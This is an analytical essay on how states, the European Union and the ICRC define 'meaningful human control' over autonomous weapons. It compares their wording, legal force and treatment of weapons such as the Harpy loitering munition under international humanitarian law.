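# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: how national, regional and humanitarian definitions compare, and what they share

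## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mainly against missiles, radars and warships. States, the European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, all say that people must keep control over these weapons, but they mean different things by control. One view is that a person has to approve each strike, while another is that it is enough for people to have designed a reliable weapon and chosen where and when to switch it on.

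### From activation to strike

Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in how they are triggered. As the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains, the weapon works from a target profile, a set of sensor characteristics that it treats as a target, such as a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed and direction of travel. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure the surroundings, and it strikes when the readings match the profile. When he was president of the ICRC, Peter Maurer said that such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user".

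A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and it also classes as autonomous some of the close-in systems that ships use against incoming missiles. A drone that navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot picks every target.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that flies over an area looking for a target and then destroys it by diving into it. It finds targets by detecting radar emissions. According to IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025), it "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets" as a fully autonomous system, and IAI advertises on its website that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. The newer Harpy NG can search for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's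 *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021).

A crew might launch a radar-seeking weapon over enemy territory at dawn. The crew knows what kind of signal will trigger it, but not whether any radar will transmit that day, which one will transmit first, or where that radar will be. If an air-defence unit parks beside a row of houses and switches on its radar at noon, the weapon will strike there and then. The crew chose the target profile, the area and the period of operation, but not the specific time or place of the strike.

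The weapon may also respond to the wrong signal. *AGM-88*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes this problem in an older kind of missile that homes on radar. The missile cannot tell friend from foe, and ambiguities in the radio spectrum make it harder to separate friendly, enemy and neutral emitters. The launching aircraft and its crew therefore have to do much of the sorting. IAI's brochure gives no error rate for the Harpy's seeker, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far the seeker reduces the problem.

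The Harpy is a clear example but probably not a typical one. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that many loitering munitions reportedly have an operator who must approve each strike. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode caution that they cannot know whether forces have fielded the autonomous features that manufacturers advertise. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service operate where civilians are absent or fenced out, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC is worried about the trend towards more kinds of target, more places of use, swarms and AI in targeting.

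### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its rules carry most of the argument about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar meets this test fairly easily because it is military by nature. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed meets it only while they are using it, and a sensor may detect the same outline in a similar truck carrying a fleeing family. People can also change status, sometimes within seconds, as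 when a soldier is wounded or surrenders and becomes protected.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must weigh the two beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and there is no formula for deciding when the harm is excessive. Attacking a radar might be lawful if it stands on an empty hill but unlawful if it stands beside a crowded clinic. The military advantage of destroying it also varies. The ICRC gives the example of a force using loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. The attacker may then judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault, provided that the assault has defined limits.

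The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. If nobody can call a weapon back after launch, the attacker can do little to fulfil the duty to cancel. In that case, according to the ICRC, the attacker may have to use a different weapon that would allow a person to intervene, if one is available.

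At the dawn launch, the crew does not yet have a specific strike to assess. In the ICRC's reading, it must instead satisfy itself that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. That is manageable for one hour over open sea and close to impossible for nine hours over a city. This is why definitions of control often include limits on area, duration and type of target.

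All these duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules, addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States and armed groups can act only through human beings, so the ICRC holds that the people using a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with the law. Article 36, a British organisation that works on the legal control of weapons, made the same point in a 2016 background paper. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process that a commander has taken into account in judging the attack lawful, not applying the rule of distinction itself.

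The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, that weapons without fear or anger could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers have, although he saw daunting technical problems. Even if he is right, a more discriminating weapon would make the commander's legal judgement easier to get right, but the commander would still have to make it. The harder question is how soon before a strike the commander must make that judgement, and how specific to the strike it must be. Existing law does not answer this explicitly, and states disagree about what it implies.

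### How the phrase entered the debate

The phrase "human control" was applied to weapons before the campaign against autonomous weapons began. Robotics experts who met in Berlin used it in 2010, as did a US Defense Department directive in 2012. The organisation Article 36 added the word "meaningful". It had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a wider demand that international law require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The paper came out on 23 April 2013, the day Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the organisation's press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

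The paper was a reply to the British government. A minister had told the House of Lords that March that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", while the government rejected a new treaty because it considered existing law sufficient. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, its own Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors, without referring to a human. The ministry added that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

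Article 36 concluded that a bare promise of human control was almost meaningless. Nobody sends out a weapon without setting some parameters for its mission, so the promise excludes nothing if setting parameters counts as control. The government's next statement somewhat supported this conclusion. In a Commons debate on 17 June 2013, which Parallel Parliament reproduces as *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated the pledge and said that a person is always involved in setting the parameters for defensive systems with an automatic mode.

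Article 36 used "meaningful" to close that gap and attached a short list of requirements to the word. It later traced the demand to two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. The threshold for meaningful control therefore lies somewhere above pressing a button when prompted. Article 36 acknowledged that the word's meaning was left open for negotiation, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague until defined.

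The words "individual attacks" are more precise, but speakers often drop them. Under IHL, a person makes the legal judgements described above for each attack, which may include several strikes on several objects. But if a single attack can cover a whole province for a week, one decision at the start covers everything within it, and human judgement is reduced without anyone breaking a rule. Article 36 wanted to prevent attacks from being defined that broadly. The ICRC also defines an attack narrowly, treating each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon.

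### A forum that works by consensus

States took up the phrase mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its separate protocols ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block what most of the others support. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties put "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) on the agenda in 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which has drafted the Geneva texts since. The group adopted a non-binding set of elements in September 2026. That November, Anews reported, the parties extended its work through 2027 and 2028 without settling whether the resulting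 instrument will be legally binding. Because any party can block a phrase it strongly opposes, the consensus rule favours phrases that several camps can read in their own way.

Both campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and governments that opposed one could accept the phrase "meaningful human control", because it has a strict and a loose reading. The campaigners argued that autonomous weapons could not meet the standard and should therefore be banned. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, described both readings in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). For some people, control means that an operator takes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target. For others, it means sound design and predictable performance, without anyone approving each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "constructive ambiguity".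 They add that the phrase let delegates move from arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins to the more tractable question of what people ought to do.

The ambiguity became a problem when drafting began. UNIDIR had already noted the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. By 2025 the expert group was working with a different formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Austria and Belgium supported it but would have preferred "meaningful", Russia objected that it was subjective, and the United States said that it was a new term and not a requirement of IHL.

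UNIDIR defended not defining "meaningful human control" on the grounds that IHL treaties also leave terms such as "unnecessary suffering" undefined. The parallel is only partly fair, because states accept that the rule on unnecessary suffering exists and argue about its reach, but they still disagree about whether a separate rule on human control exists at all.

### Comparing definitions fairly

Much confusion comes from mixing up definitions of the weapon, which specify the systems under discussion, with definitions of the control, which specify what people must do with those systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini show how much the choice of weapon definition alone changes which systems count as autonomous. The US Defense Department's definition requires only that a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it covers the Harpy, several missile-defence systems and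 arguably landmines. British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and no existing weapon can do that. A government using the British definition could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it has.

Some texts define autonomous weapons by their lack of meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without such control, and Article 36 proposed a similar working definition the same year. This is convenient for a campaign, since banning the weapon then amounts to requiring control. But it makes comparison awkward, because nobody can say whether the Harpy is an autonomous weapon until they have settled the original question of how much control is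 enough. The functional definition includes the Harpy regardless of how much control people have over it, so the discussion can turn to how they use it.

With the weapon held constant, texts on control can be compared on five questions: what is controlled (the weapon, its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack), who exercises the control (an operator, a commander, or the state through its designers and testers), when they exercise it, to what standard, and what legal force the text has. Comparisons often ignore legal force, which is unfair because an advocacy group can ask for a strict rule it will not have to follow, while a defence ministry has to run its forces under whatever it signs. A weaker text that binds somebody may therefore constrain more than a stronger one that binds nobody. Omitting an issue such as timing from a text is also not the same as rejecting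 limits on it.

The two British positions of 2013 make a small trial.

| Question | UK government's pledge | Article 36's demand |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | The operation of weapon systems | Each individual attack |
| By whom? | People, not further specified | The operator and those who plan the attack |
| When? | "Always"; in automatic defensive modes, a person sets the parameters | At least when the attack begins |
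| To what standard? | None given | "Meaningful", which setting parameters alone does not satisfy |
| With what legal force? | A statement of policy to Parliament | None; a proposal for national and international law |

The two positions differ more in the first row than in the use of the word "meaningful". A government can keep the operation of a weapon system under human control, as it defines the term, through a nine-hour flight in which no person considers any particular target. Such a flight would not meet Article 36's demand even if the word "meaningful" were removed.

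## National definitions: control, judgement or involvement

Governments that accept the same law of war use different terms for the role people must play when a weapon selects its own targets. The United States refers to human judgement, the United Kingdom to human involvement, and Germany, Austria, Russia and China to human control. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, counts three such formulas among Australia's coalition partners alone, all based on the same body of law.

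Whether a government says "control", "judgement" or "involvement" is a poor guide to how strict it is. Russia insists on control but opposes any new rule about it, while the United States avoids the word but subjects its own weapons to a long list of internal requirements. None of the national definitions creates an obligation towards other states. The American one binds a ministry, and most of the others are policies or diplomatic positions that a government can revise with a new statement.

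### United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American formula comes from an internal order, Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. The department reissued it on 25 January 2023, the first major update according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version had the same clause.

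This rule concerns the weapon's design, which must leave room for judgement. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

The directive's other clauses spell out most of what the formula requires, and they include much of what other governments call control. Testing must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or prompt the operator for more input. Operators need an interface they can understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise this judgement.

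Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Some defensive weapons, such as a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship, are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. An American Harpy would presumably need both approvals, because it searches for radars.

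This process does not prohibit any category of weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) read the directive as facilitating the continued development of autonomous weapons if the department follows existing law, its own procedures and its ethical principles.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes abroad, and that the United States still has no government-wide policy. Within the department, the directive excludes cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and mines, so a landmine may meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon without being subject to the directive's rules.

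### Why Washington prefers judgement to control

American diplomats set out their reasons in a 2018 working paper for the expert group on human-machine interaction. They argued that an operator can control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, for example by reflexively approving each strike the system recommends. Conversely, a commander who has studied the target and its surroundings might conclude that an automated seeker will hit the right vehicle more reliably than a gunner steering by hand. Giving up manual control would then carry out the commander's intention better.

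In the United States' view, it matters most that a person has thought about the decision to use force, and control is one of several ways to ensure this. It calls for "appropriate" levels of judgement because it saw no fixed level that would suit every weapon, kind of warfare and function within a weapon.

There is also a legal argument for requiring judgement rather than control. The treaty rules on proportionality and precautions call for judgement, but they do not expressly require anyone to control a munition after launch. An artillery crew, for example, has no control over a shell once it leaves the barrel. Supporters of control mostly reply that the rules imply control, since an attacker who cannot direct or limit a weapon cannot make an attack conform to any judgement.

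The operator who approves strikes by reflex is an odd example for the American side to use, because Article 36 had already used a similar one to argue that control must be meaningful. The United States and Article 36 agree that approval without understanding is worth very little, but they disagree about what else the law should require once a commander has made a sound decision.

In the expert group's final session, Pakistan's delegate argued that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act, according to an unofficial machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A commander may take every care before launching a weapon and still have no means of making it follow the decision. That care might be enough under a rule framed around judgement, but a rule framed around control also requires the means.

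In practice the American position falls on both sides of that line. The directive requires engagements to stay within the commander's intended time and area, so it constrains the weapon's behaviour as well as the commander's state of mind. In the same Geneva session, according to Pakistan's delegate, the United States proposed that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before use. The United States seems to object to control as a separate legal standard more than to the practical measures described as control.

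"Appropriate" is the weaker part of the formula. Human Rights Watch said the wording recognises the value of human judgement, but counted it among the ambiguities that the 2023 revision left unresolved. A vague standard can acquire a meaning through use, as "reasonable" has in the courts. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening with the directive, because the department has shared little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

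### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

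Some people who wanted changes did not want fewer safeguards. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for a modest update with tighter definitions, arguing that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. The 90 days ended in early September with no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

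The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act would write the directive's formula into law, requiring the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Draft text from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) combines the same requirement with a policy of using autonomy as widely as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight", where "continuous" is stronger than any word in the directive's formula.

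The authorisation act was still a bill in mid-November, judging by Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress passes the clause, the Pentagon will no longer be able to drop the formula by reissuing a directive, but it will still have wide discretion over what counts as appropriate.

### United Kingdom: "context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted its current formula in June 2022, in a policy statement on artificial intelligence called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The statement requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry said this could be real-time supervision, or control exercised by setting the system's operational parameters. It thus accepted, where the context makes it appropriate, the parameter-setting that Article 36 had rejected as insufficient in 2013.

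The UK repeated the formula in its reply when the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views under General Assembly resolution 78/241. Gerald Mako describes the reply in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), a comparison of European positions. The government said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. It added that the involvement must amount to meaningful human control, enough to satisfy its policies and ethical principles and international humanitarian law.

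This pledge could rule out a real weapon, whereas no existing weapon met the definition in the older British doctrine. But the pledge sets no minimum level of involvement, and it can rule out a weapon only after the ministry has decided how much involvement the context requires. A government can keep such a pledge by changing its view of the context. The pledge is national policy and is not backed by a treaty or statute.

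In Geneva in 2026, the British delegation defended its approach more fully against Portugal's argument that control must be inherently human. It said that human mechanisms are "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that compliance with IHL may require. Armed forces control weapons through orders and supervision, but also through testing, technical limits and restrictions on where a unit may use them. On the British account, the essential human contribution is the legal judgement about an attack's expected effects, and all these measures put that judgement into practice. Concentrating on one person's responsibility at one moment would overlook the other controls.

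The British account of control is hard to fault as a description of military practice. A watch officer on a warship may have seconds to decide, and can decide well only because other people tested the weapon and set its limits months earlier. But a government could point to many technical controls to excuse very little human control. Pakistan's delegate replied that people take all of these measures anyway, whether limiting the area and duration of use, setting the target profile or keeping the ability to deactivate the weapon. If so, the British could include the word "human" without giving anything up, and leaving it out lets readers infer that a machine could control itself. The British delegate did insist on preserving human judgement, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

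Mako finds that the British position closely resembles the American one. Both governments prefer a flexible standard, regard existing law as adequate and have declined to support negotiations on a binding treaty. He attributes the similarity partly to the close military cooperation between the two countries. However, the British government accepts "meaningful human control" as the result that human involvement should produce, while the American directive does not.

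### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Since 2021, France and Germany have jointly promoted a two-tier approach, in which a binding instrument would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate all others. In September 2025, they and 37 other CCW parties declared the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. France and Germany differ over how much human control the second tier requires.

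Germany's position is the stricter of the two. According to Mako, it requires that humans make the decision over life and death and retain control at all times, although the level of control depends on the operational context and the weapon. Control covers both design and use. Germany holds that IHL directly requires meaningful human control, and guidelines for the German armed forces reject lethal systems that operate outside meaningful human oversight. The guidelines give the position some force domestically, but Germany's national security strategy does not address military AI, and Mako finds little detailed conceptual work behind the principle.

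France would prohibit "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", which it describes as operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would require sufficient human control over "partially autonomous" weapons, through policies and measures that cover the weapon's entire life. French delegates have specified that people exercise control and judgement during development and programming, and again when they define the framework in which the weapon will operate. The amount and timing of control depend on the weapon, the context and the mission plan.

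The French prohibition is narrow because it bans weapons outside a force's own chain of command, which few armed forces would want. Almost everything in dispute falls into the partly autonomous group, where the limits depend on how "sufficient" is interpreted. Mako connects this flexibility with France's emphasis on strategic autonomy and its early investment in military AI, for which it published a strategy in 2019.

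France and Germany might disagree about a radar-hunting weapon. A French commander could argue that it never left human control, because programmers had fixed the target profile, planners had defined its area and a crew had launched it under orders. A German lawyer would have to ask whether anyone had made the decision over life and death for the soldiers operating the radar. Germany accepts control in design, so the answer may be yes, but Germany's phrase "at all times" makes that harder to argue. This matters in practice because the two countries, with Spain, have been developing a combat aircraft meant to fly alongside highly autonomous unmanned aircraft.

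The Netherlands also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but places that control early in the process. In a 2017 working paper for the expert group, it described a "wider loop" in which people choose the target and the weapon, assess the likely civilian harm and plan the attack. A person can therefore be in the loop without being able to stop the weapon after launch, so the Dutch wording covers more in practice than the similar German phrase would suggest. Like the British and French formulas, it is a government position and not a legal obligation.

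Mako places the Netherlands with Nordic, Baltic and eastern European governments that stress operational context and existing law over rigid definitions. The grouping is rough, since Norway defended the word "control" at length in Geneva in 2026 and gave some of the best reasons on record for it.

### Austria and the supporters of a treaty

Austria wants human control to become an explicit legal requirement. In 2018 it proposed, with Brazil and Chile, to negotiate a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons. These functions are the selection and attack of targets, whereas the American directive refers to "the use of force" in general.

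Austria had not softened its position by September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript, records its delegate arguing that humans "must always remain in control" and that the parties should begin negotiating a protocol. Her main reason was legal clarity, and she warned that if every government relies on its own approach and interpretation, the differences could undermine the application of international law. Governments already use a range of formulas, which gives her warning some support.

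Panama's delegation argued that the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all demand a great deal of human control and reasoning. It also argued that courts need to be able to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. Responsibility is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not require them to control each strike, since a commander who approves a deployment can be responsible for it without doing so.

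Norway's delegate gave three reasons for keeping human control at the centre of the text. It preserves a central role for people as armed forces delegate more tasks to machines. It makes clear that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts. It also requires that people be able to direct and limit the weapon so that its effects match what the command chain decided. Only the third reason depends on the word "control", because a well-drafted rule on judgement could secure the other two. The American formula addresses this third reason least directly.

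States that favour the term "control" generally accept that it can be intermittent or indirect. Norway's delegate said that control need not be constant or direct and that its form varies with the context. Bangladesh, which backed an immediate start to treaty negotiations, accepted that people may exercise control indirectly but warned against involvement that becomes "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria also warned against nominal involvement. These states and the United States therefore disagree less than their different terms suggest, and much of their disagreement is about whether there should be a binding rule at all.

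Austria's demand is a negotiating position and is not legally binding until states conclude a treaty. Its supporters can still argue that existing international humanitarian law requires human control, but they need other states to accept this interpretation.

### China: a narrow class of unacceptable weapons

China approaches the question from the weapon's side. In a working paper of July 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

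- The weapon carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout the entire task.
- Nobody can terminate its operation once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its own functions beyond what people expect.

The list is usually read as requiring all five characteristics, and on that reading almost no weapon qualifies. The fourth, killing regardless of target, narrows the category considerably. IHL already prohibits the use of such indiscriminate weapons, so a ban that also requires the other four characteristics covers less than existing law does. The Harpy would fall outside the category for two reasons, since it seeks radar emissions and does not expand its own functions. China could support such a prohibition without giving up any weapon a military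 planner would be likely to want.

A weapon in the acceptable category may be highly autonomous, but it must comply with IHL and always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Taken literally, that last requirement would be stricter than the American, British or French formula.

Some weapons fit neither category. A radar-seeking weapon that nobody can recall after launch, for example, does not count as unacceptable under the five characteristics, but it does not count as acceptable either if people must be able to suspend it at any time. The paper does not explain how states should treat such weapons, although most of the present dispute is about them. The gap lets China call for a prohibition and remain free to develop autonomous weapons, but the categories alone do not prove that this was the purpose.

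The paper creates no legal obligation for China. In September 2026 the Chinese delegation welcomed the expert group's report and supported further development of rules within the CCW, but did not mention the five characteristics again.

### Russia: control on each state's terms

Russia's delegate told the same September meeting that human control over the functioning of these weapons is an important part of ensuring compliance with IHL. He added that states themselves should decide on the "specific forms and methods of such control". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and said that autonomous weapons offer large advantages that could reduce the harmful effects of their use.

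There is a reasonable case for national discretion, because armed forces differ in equipment, doctrine and chains of command, and a method that works for a ship may not work for an infantry unit. The United States and Britain make a similar argument, but they have published what they expect of a weapon or its users, so critics can test a new system against those documents. Russia's statement affirms a principle but gives other governments no standard for judging whether control is missing.

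The Russian formula is therefore the broadest in wording but one of the loosest in effect. It lets a state choose every form and method of control, so a launch order can satisfy it, even though "control over the functioning" of a weapon sounds more demanding than judgement over the use of force.

### Israel and Türkiye: no continuous control

Israel accepts that "control and human judgment" are needed, but resists any wording that could turn them into a separate legal test. Its delegate objected in 2026 that reading the older phrase "human judgment and control" as a single concept encourages people to infer ongoing control over the weapon's operation. People can also exercise judgement through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, none of which requires a supervisor to watch throughout.

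Israel argues more broadly that IHL requires the use of a weapon to comply with its rules, but does not prescribe the decision-making process that leads to that outcome. Israel therefore objected to text that would require people to determine that each use will comply. It proposed instead that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided that the use of LAWS will comply" with IHL.

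The point about continuous control is sound, and most defenders of control accept it. Replacing a test of process with a test of outcome goes considerably further. IHL also regulates process in places, including through its rules on precautions. If compliance alone were enough, a weapon that struck only lawful targets would pass the test even if nobody had verified the targets or weighed the expected harm. Israel seems to expect people to do both, since it mentions planning and activation, but its proposed sentence would not require them to.

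Türkiye recorded a similar reservation just before the expert group adopted its report. According to the UN transcript, the Turkish delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its delegate did not want agreed language to suggest that the protocol's rules bind it as customary law. She also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and asked that nothing in the report restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code and training data. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, so commercial interests may well have reinforced its legal concerns.

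### The formulas side by side

The last column gives what each government's own wording places under human control or judgement, which is often broader than any individual strike.

| State | Headline formula | Source | Legal force | What is controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09, reissued January 2023 | Binds the Defense Department; under revision since June 2026 | The use of force, through the weapon's design and the care of its users |
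| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Defence policy statement, June 2022, and later UN submission | National policy | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
| Germany | Meaningful human control, retained at all times | Statements to the expert group, as the Lieber Institute reports them | Government position, with military guidelines | The decision over life and death, in design and in use |
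| France | Sufficient human control within a responsible chain of command | Submission to the UN Secretary-General, as the Lieber Institute reports it | Government position | The weapon across its whole life |
| Netherlands | Meaningful human control in a "wider loop" | Working paper, 2017 | Government position | The targeting process, mainly before launch |
| Austria | Meaningful human control | Joint proposal with Brazil and Chile, 2018 | Proposal for a binding treaty | The critical functions of selecting and attacking targets |
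| China | Always under human control, for acceptable weapons | Working paper, July 2022 | Negotiating position | The weapon, which people can suspend at any time |
| Russia | Human control, in forms each state chooses | Statement of September 2026, in the United Nations transcript | Diplomatic position | The functioning of the weapon |
| Israel | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect | Statement of September 2026, in the United Nations transcript | Diplomatic position; no standalone rule | The use of the weapon, judged by whether it complies with IHL |
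| Türkiye | Control and human judgement, without constant direct control | Statement of September 2026, in the United Nations transcript | Recorded understanding; no new legal standard | The use of the weapon, within each state's existing obligations |

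## The European Union and other regional texts

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Austria all belong to the European Union, but the EU has never settled on one definition of human control. In his comparison for the Lieber Institute, Mako points out that defence remains a core national competence, so the members share a baseline rather than a unified approach. The baseline appears in European Parliament resolutions, EU diplomats' statements at the United Nations, and a regulation on defence spending. Only the regulation is law, and its rule on autonomous weapons applies only to projects that seek EU funding.

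### The Parliament's two resolutions

The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) passed on 12 September by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Six political groups jointly tabled it, including the centre-right European People's Party, the social democrats and the Greens. They wanted the EU to adopt a common position before the CCW parties met that November. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) quotes the resolution's central demand that people keep meaningful control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment".

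The last three words make this stricter than the Dutch "wider loop", in which people may exercise all their control before launch. They are ambiguous, however, because "deployment" could mean the whole flight or only sending the weapon out.

The resolution also defines the weapons as systems that lack meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", as quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. On a literal reading, the dawn launch lacked the control the Parliament wanted, because the crew chose no individual radar. The Parliament seems to have intended a broad definition, since its summary includes missiles capable of selective targeting.

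In January 2021 the Parliament adopted a broader resolution on civil and military uses of artificial intelligence, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. It called for a person always to have the means to correct, halt or disable an AI system that behaves unexpectedly. It also called for the decision to select a target and take lethal action to be made by a person exercising meaningful control and judgement. Few public bodies have adopted texts that call for more. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would fail the first demand, and one that finds a radar to attack on its own would fail the second. The vote was much closer than in 2018, but the resolution also covered civilian matters such as health and justice, so the margin is a poor measure of opinion on weapons.

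Neither resolution is binding. The member states' governments set the EU's foreign and defence policy in the Council, generally by unanimity, and the Parliament can only urge them to adopt a position.

### Why the 2018 definition is circular

Defining autonomous weapons by their lack of human control makes comparison awkward and causes a worse problem for anyone drafting rules. Suppose a weapon counts as autonomous only if people lack meaningful control over its selection and attack of targets, and a rule requires people to keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons. The rule could not regulate any weapon, because it would apply only to weapons that already breach it. A weapon under meaningful human control would not count as autonomous, so the rule would not cover it.

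A ban with the same definition also works, because prohibiting weapons that lack meaningful control means requiring such control over every weapon a state wants to keep. The Parliament's demand is therefore coherent, although it wanted a ban and asked for control over "weapon systems" in general.

The Parliament's definition is difficult to combine with the two-tier approach, which EU diplomats support, because the second tier may have nothing left to regulate. A government could say that its radar-seeking weapon is under meaningful control because planners set its area and target profile. The weapon would then not count as autonomous, so neither a treaty's limits on duration nor its testing requirements for autonomous weapons would apply to it.

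This slip is easy to make, and it appears in Mako's own article for the Lieber Institute. The article introduces lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, then describes the EU's insistence on meaningful human control over them.

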